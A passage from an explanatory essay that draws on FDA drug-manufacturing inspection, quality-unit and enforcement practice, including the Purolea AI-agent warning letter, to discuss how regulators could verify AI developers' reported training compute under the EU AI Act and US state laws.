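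An insider is also more likely to come forward when more people know. A secret training run on 16,384 chips would need engineers, data specialists and people to keep the machines working, and any of them could report it. But the employee who fills in the form might be the only person needed to change the assumed utilisation from 40 to 33 per cent. The colleagues who ran the training might never see the figure sent to the regulator.

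Global Calcium tried to encourage reports with a box for anonymous complaints, but undermined the anonymity by putting it at the main entrance, directly beneath a security camera, where staff collected their lunch tokens.

### The cases that nobody detects

All six cases are public because somebody noticed a problem, so they can't show how common falsification is. They are also a poor guide to which methods work. Suppose 20 firms delete results and investigators catch half of them, while 100 firms secretly test a good sample in place of a bad one and investigators catch 2 per cent. The FDA would publish ten letters about deletion and two about swapped samples. A reader of the letters would conclude that deletion was five times as common as swapping, when it was a fifth as common.

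The letters also reflect where investigators look. FDA cases about laboratory data came first, and cases about factory equipment became more frequent when investigators began to check it. The increase could have occurred even if operators had been writing false entries at the same rate for decades.

The same caution applies to the traces. In most of these cases a second record contradicted the first, but a case without a contradiction would rarely have come to light. If Interpharm's software had not logged deletions, the investigator would have seen only passing results. If Able's new chemist had kept quiet about the bottle of tablets, the company might have gone on selling them. Able's bankruptcy lawyer said that without the company's own report "production might still be going on".

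Random checks on firms that nobody suspects would give a better idea of how common falsification is. If investigators compared 300 randomly chosen batches from across the industry with the machine data and found no false entries, they could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one batch in a hundred had such an entry. The result would not cover falsehoods that the machine data could not reveal. There are probably too few AI models near the compute thresholds for a survey of this size, but a regulator could perhaps check them all.

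## Independent review, inspection and penalties

A regulator that wanted to check every AI model near a compute threshold would need the right to see developers' logs and some way to punish those who refused. The FDA has both powers over drug firms, but its investigators visit most factories only once every few years, so the firms do most of the checking themselves.

### A unit that can refuse a batch

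Each firm must have a quality unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging and finished medicines, including medicines that contractors make for the firm. According to eCFR's *Responsibilities of quality control unit*, the unit also approves or rejects procedures and specifications that affect the product. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the unit to review all of a batch's production records before the firm releases it, so a production manager can't release a batch alone.

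The unit's members are supposed to be independent of production, but they are still employees of the firm and depend on the same owners. FDA's *Ava Inc* (2026), a warning letter of 14 April, shows how little independence this arrangement can provide. Ava makes medicines and active ingredients in Illinois. Its own procedure required quality assurance to be separate from quality control, but quality control staff had given final approval for finished products since at least 2023. Ava blamed high staff turnover.

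Ava's analysts shared a login and could delete data, and investigators found deleted test sequences in a recycle bin. One written procedure told analysts to run a trial test first and leave the result out of the raw data. In one case the trial result was outside the permitted range, so the analyst repeated the test and reported a result that passed. This practice, known as testing into compliance, was part of the firm's official instructions, which the quality unit is supposed to approve.

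Larger companies have similar problems. RAPS reports that the FDA told Genzyme, a biotechnology company, that updates to its records could not always be attributed to a specific person, and blamed its quality unit for poor oversight. The FDA's most common objection in fiscal 2024 was that firms had not followed their quality unit's procedures. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, cites an FDA official's count of 184 such objections.

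An AI developer could set up a similar group outside the training team to check each run record and sign the compute figure before the developer reported it. The group would find it harder to refuse approval than a drug firm's quality unit does. A drug firm that rejects one batch has others to sell, whereas a developer may have spent months on a single model and announced its release date. The group would probably need to report to the board, and the developer would have to write down in advance what the group could block.

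In its data-integrity guidance, the FDA also says that a drug firm must fully investigate any suspected falsification of required records, whatever the intent and however the firm learned of it. The firm must determine the effect on patients, the product and the data, and find and correct the root cause. Under a similar rule for AI developers, if an engineer wrote in a team chat that a token count looked too low, a manager could not settle the matter in a private conversation. The developer would have to open an investigation and keep a record of its conclusions.

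### Purolea and the advice of an AI agent

In October 2025, FDA investigators spent three days at Purolea Cosmetics Lab in Livonia, Michigan. The company made homeopathic drugs, including two sold for shingles and genital herpes. FDA's warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), describes insects, filth and leaves in the building. Purolea released its products without testing them for harmful microbes, and accepted its suppliers' test certificates without establishing that they were reliable. Its quality unit had not made sure anyone reviewed the batch records before release.

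Purolea told the investigators that it had used AI agents to help comply with FDA rules. The agents had produced its specifications, procedures and master records, but the company had not checked whether these documents were accurate or met the requirements. It had also sold drugs without process validation, which is evidence that a manufacturing process reliably gives a good product. When the investigators pointed this out, the company said it had not known about the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

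The FDA dealt with this under an existing rule, § 211.22(c), which makes the quality unit responsible for approving procedures and specifications. Purolea had stopped making drugs by the date of the letter, 2 April 2026. If it started again, an authorised person from its quality unit would have to review and clear anything an agent produced or recommended. The FDA also asked how Purolea would verify the unexpired products still on sale, advised it to hire a consultant to audit the whole operation, and warned that the agency might seize products or seek an injunction.

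The trade article *Use of AI Agents leads to the first FDA Warning Letter* treats this letter as the agency's first about AI. A lawyer quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) thought the FDA objected because nobody had reviewed the AI-drafted documents and they were completely wrong, not because AI had been used to draft them.

The case settles who is responsible, but it is a poor test of human review. The lawyer's impression was that nobody at Purolea knew enough to recognise bad advice. If that is right, requiring an employee's signature would have changed only the paperwork. An AI developer has plenty of experts. Its more likely failure is that an agent prepares the compute estimate and leaves out the synthetic data, and a busy engineer approves the estimate without reading it. By the FDA's reasoning, the developer would be as responsible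 for the omission as if the engineer had made it.

### What inspectors may see, and what counts as obstruction

The FDA's power to inspect comes from section 704 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Investigators may enter a factory at reasonable times and examine its equipment, materials, processes and records. They do not have to give a drug firm advance notice. The agency can also request records before an inspection or instead of one.

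Since 2012, obstruction has been enough to make a drug adulterated. Under section 501(j), this happens if the factory's owner or staff delay, deny or limit an inspection, or refuse to allow it. The agency's guidance, FDA's *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device* (2024), gives examples of behaviour that may count:

- leaving an investigator in a conference room for an unreasonable time without the necessary documents or people
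- sending staff home and telling the investigator that the factory isn't producing anything
- removing columns from a spreadsheet before handing it over
- locking an electronic worksheet so that the investigator can't search or sort it.

The FDA accepts reasonable explanations. For example, a firm may need extra time to collect a large volume of records, or may require the investigator to put on sterile clothing before entering a clean area.

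The examples about spreadsheets would apply to AI training records with almost no changes. A developer could export a scheduler log without the column that shows how many chips each job used, and the file would look complete to anyone who had never seen the original. A rule like section 501(j) could also let an AI regulator act when it can't establish the true figure. If a developer withheld its logs without good reason, the regulator could presume that the model was above the threshold until the developer showed otherwise. Without that presumption, a developer whose model was close to the threshold might choose to be fined for withholding the logs rather than disclose them and take on the duties that would follow.

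Section 704 generally exempts a firm's financial data, pricing data and some research data from inspection. This makes sense for a drug factory, because prices reveal little about how workers made a tablet. In an AI law, the same exemptions would keep inspectors from the most useful evidence. An inspector who reconciles chip-hours needs the cloud bills, and a developer that wants to hide part of a training run would probably label it as research.

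### From a list of objections to a prosecution

The usual stages appear below in order of severity. A firm may never reach the later ones, and the FDA can skip some of them.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Form 483 | Investigators give management a list of the conditions they object to |
| Classification | The FDA decides that no action is needed, leaves the firm to correct the problems voluntarily, or recommends official action |
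| Warning letter | The FDA publishes the violations and requests a written reply within 15 working days |
| Import alert | Border officials can detain a foreign firm's products without examining them |
| Seizure, injunction or consent decree | A court orders officials to take the goods or the firm to stop, or approves terms that the firm has accepted |
| Prosecution | The Department of Justice brings criminal charges against the company or its managers |

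FDA's *Office of Compliance 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says the office issued 970 classification letters and more than 125 warning letters to drug manufacturers that year. It describes warning letters as one of the main ways to get firms to comply voluntarily. The letters are not final decisions, and a firm can reply with evidence.

The FDA can demand a lot from a firm with unreliable data. It asked Ava, for example, for an independent investigation that included interviews with former employees, a review of five years of trial tests, and an assessment of the risk to patients. It also asked whether the people responsible could still influence the data, and wanted Ava to commit to annual audits for at least two years. Many of these demands would suit an AI developer with a false compute figure, since the same people and software may have produced figures for its other models.

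Import alerts work quickly because the FDA doesn't have to win a court case first. In 2025, it added 76 firms to the alerts for manufacturing violations. For 55 of them, the main basis was something other than an ordinary inspection, such as the records a firm sent in, its failure to send any, or tests of its products. Fifteen warning letters also followed requests for records. These results are encouraging for AI regulators, who will do much of their work by letter. But the FDA can hold a firm's shipment at the border if the firm ignores it, and regulators can't do the same with a model that customers reach over the internet.

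In a consent decree, the firm agrees to a court order, so a breach can be contempt of court. The order often stops production until an outside expert certifies that the factory meets the rules. Criminal law applies to individuals as well as companies. Selling an adulterated drug can be a misdemeanour, punishable by up to a year in prison, even if nobody meant to break the law. Intent to defraud or mislead makes it a felony, punishable by up to three years.

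### Does the system make medicines better?

Data integrity is a large part of the FDA's work. RAPS quotes an agency compliance officer who called it the biggest issue that investigators identify. Figures on how often warning letters mention it are hard to compare because they cover different sets of letters. IntuitionLabs cites analyses that found it in about 80 per cent of drug manufacturing letters in fiscal 2016 and 57 per cent in fiscal 2018, excluding pharmacies that mix their own medicines in the second case. The 15 per cent estimate it gives for fiscal 2025 covers all warning letters, many of which have nothing to do with factories. In calendar 2025, for example, over 180 of the drug compliance office's 314 letters concerned unapproved or misbranded drugs.

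The industry specialists Pazhayattil, Ingram and Bhimavarapu (2025) provide a better like-for-like comparison in their review of 85 letters to makers of finished drugs. According to IntuitionLabs' account of the review, data-integrity problems appeared in 60 per cent of the letters to Indian sites, 21 per cent of those to Chinese sites and 10 per cent of those to American sites. These are shares of letters, so they do not show that Indian factories in general falsify more.

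Inspection results are hard to compare between countries too. In its *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* for fiscal 2025, the FDA classified 18 per cent of 1,309 inspections, including some by foreign partners, as needing official action. The figure was 21.6 per cent in the United States and 8.0 per cent in China. Chinese factories might be better, but they might also have had more warning, or the FDA might have chosen different kinds of factory to visit.

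Such a percentage can mislead when the mix of inspections changes, as it did during the pandemic. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Drug Safety* (2024) that the share of inspections needing official action, the worst result, rose from 13 per cent in fiscal 2019 to 30 per cent in fiscal 2021. But total inspections fell from 1,671 to 365, so the number needing official action fell by about half, from roughly 217 to 110. Routine visits had largely stopped, and investigators were concentrating on factories they already had reason to suspect.

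*FDA's lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says* (Eglovitch, 2023) describes a Health Affairs study that used this disruption. Emily Cuddy, an economist at Duke University, and colleagues counted monthly inspections from 2012 to 2022 and examined their outcomes in five foreign regions. Their warning that deferring inspections may have consequences is plausible, but inspection outcomes are an imperfect measure of drug quality because problems at uninspected factories don't appear in them. To find out whether inspections improve medicines, researchers would need an independent measure of quality, such as laboratory tests of tablets bought from pharmacies. They would also have to compare factories that the FDA had visited more and less often for reasons unrelated to their quality.

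It is also unclear how often firms reoffend. Global Calcium and Tentamus both had record-keeping problems at more than one inspection, but two firms are too few to estimate a rate. A useful estimate would come from tracking every firm that received a data-integrity letter and counting how many had the same kind of problem at the next full inspection.

### Weeks of warning, or none

The FDA has usually inspected American factories without notice but has often given foreign ones weeks to prepare. In 2013, the head of its India office proposed making every inspection there unannounced or short-notice. Chemjobber (2019), a chemistry blog, quotes the journalist Katherine Eban's account of one early visit, planned for a Monday in January 2014. The investigators feared the plant had heard they were coming, so they arrived on the Sunday. Eban says the programme had an immediate effect, but her account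 is a narrative, not a controlled comparison.

The FDA began a more careful trial of unannounced inspections in India and China in March 2022. According to GAO, the FDA planned about 250 unannounced inspections and 250 announced at least eight weeks ahead. Inspections with up to 72 hours' notice count as unannounced. By May 2024, investigators had started 110 unannounced inspections and 32 announced ones, and the FDA expected the final evaluation to take several more years. Two early visits failed because one factory had gone out of business and another said it was not ready.

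Even the full trial could miss a modest effect. If official action followed 13 per cent of the announced inspections and 20 per cent of the unannounced ones, the difference would only just be statistically significant. The FDA decided not to wait for the full trial and announced in May 2025 that it would expand unannounced inspections abroad. It said that it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often at foreign facilities as at American ones, even though the foreign facilities were warned of inspections in advance. That claim appears to cover food and other products as well as drugs, so it can't be compared with the drug figures above.

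Another reason for surprise inspections is that even short notice gives a company time to destroy records. Global Calcium's head of production deleted his planning files in one evening. With eight weeks' notice, an AI developer could relabel jobs, brief its engineers and delete old chats. Surprise would help less if the developer had already sent hashes of its logs to an outsider.

Another weakness of foreign inspections is that investigators have generally relied on the factory to provide an interpreter. The FDA has designed a separate trial to test whether independent interpreters make a difference. An inspector at an AI company would have a similar problem with the databases. If one of the developer's engineers writes every query and explains every result, the inspector sees only what that engineer chooses to look for, so the inspector should bring someone who can write the queries.

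### What AI regulators can do now

The European Commission has the strongest powers of the AI regulators. Under the AI Act, it can request a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance, which would presumably include run logs. If that isn't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model, appoint independent experts to help, and ask for access to the model or its source code. But the Act's provisions on general-purpose models, as adopted in 2024, do not give officials a right to enter a developer's premises and look through its systems, so the Commission would depend mainly on compute figures sent by the developer.

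The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, such as a false compute figure, in response to a request. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose the same fine for refusing access to the model. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market, which is the closest European equivalent to an import alert. The Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of it.

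The American state laws are weaker on records. California's SB 53 does not require developers to report their training compute or give officials routine access to run logs. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not misrepresent how they follow their safety frameworks, but a wrong compute figure might not violate either rule. A developer that understated its compute to avoid being covered by the law could still be liable for failing to publish the required documents if someone discovered the true figure.

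SB 53 requires large developers to offer an anonymous way to report concerns, and it gives special whistleblower protection to employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the token counter or an accountant who pays the cloud bills is more likely than other employees to notice a missing training segment, but might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

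New York's RAISE Act will allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like California's law, it does not require developers to file their run logs. It also has no whistleblower section, so employees would depend on the state's general labour law. A developer whose run cost $17 million, as in the earlier example, might accept a $1 million fine as a business expense.

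An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large frontier developers to have an annual independent audit from 2028. An auditor inside the company could compare the compute figure with the scheduler logs and the bills. That will depend on the scope of the audit, because an auditor checking only that a developer had followed its safety framework could finish without opening a training log. Drug law offers a useful precedent, since the FDA often recommends outside consultants but told Ava that hiring one would not relieve the company of its own obligations.

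### The argument over an FDA for AI

Many people who propose "an FDA for AI" mean a regulator that approves models before release. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI development above a certain scale. Later that year, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, drew lessons from the FDA in *Safe before sale*. It recommended that regulators examine safety evidence directly throughout a model's development, and that developers be responsible for proving their models safe enough.

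Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined FDA-style regulation of AI in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They saw several ways in which it fits AI poorly: models are harder to define as products than pills are, the harms to test for are not well understood, and several organisations may share in developing and using one system.

Inspecting records avoids some of these difficulties. A regulator can check how many tokens a developer used without deciding whether the model is safe, much as an FDA investigator can compare a batch record with a machine log without running a clinical trial. Someone must still decide which compute counts, however. Drug inspectors clearly find false records, but nobody has shown convincingly how much this improves the medicines that patients receive.

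Cost is a serious objection for small developers. If record-keeping, audits and inspections cost $2 million per model, they would add almost 12 per cent to the cost of a $17 million training run but only 0.4 per cent to that of a $500 million one. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argued in 2023 that some large technology companies were encouraging fear of AI because they did not want to compete with open-source developers, and that lobbyists were using this fear to promote damaging laws. Fixed costs would favour larger developers even if he is wrong about the companies' motives.

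The Purolea case gives this objection some support. The small firm turned to an AI agent because it did not understand the rules, though its customers still needed protection from untested products. Compute thresholds and revenue tests exempt most small AI developers. The burden would be heaviest for a company that is training its first model above the threshold and might have no compliance staff. A regulator could reduce that burden by supplying free software that saves the basic run record automatically.

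Secrecy is a stronger objection to inspection for AI than for medicines. FDA investigators routinely see confidential processes, and federal law forbids them to reveal trade secrets. But stolen model weights can be used immediately, without the factory that a stolen drug recipe would require. Inspectors can usually verify compute from job histories, token counts and bills, without seeing the weights. These records can still reveal how a developer trains its models, but viewing them on the developer's premises would reduce the risk of a leak.

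Staffing is the most discouraging part of the FDA's experience. GAO reported that vacancies among drug investigators rose from 25 in November 2021 to 51 in June 2024. Over roughly the same period, the FDA hired 105 people into its main group of about 230 positions and lost 105. The causes included pay, heavy workloads, poor training and constant travel. Seven of the FDA's nine investigator positions in China were empty. The agency carried out 1,065 inspections in fiscal 2023 and had about 4,700 factories to cover, so at that rate it could visit each one about every four and a half years on average.

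An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to inspect than a drug regulator and could manage with a small team. It would still need people who know how a large training run works, and most of them work for the developers or could earn much more there. Former employees would have this knowledge, but they might own shares in the company they inspect or hope to return to it. Banning inspectors from holding such shares and requiring a waiting period before they could join a developer would reduce the conflict of interest, but would also make the job harder to fill.
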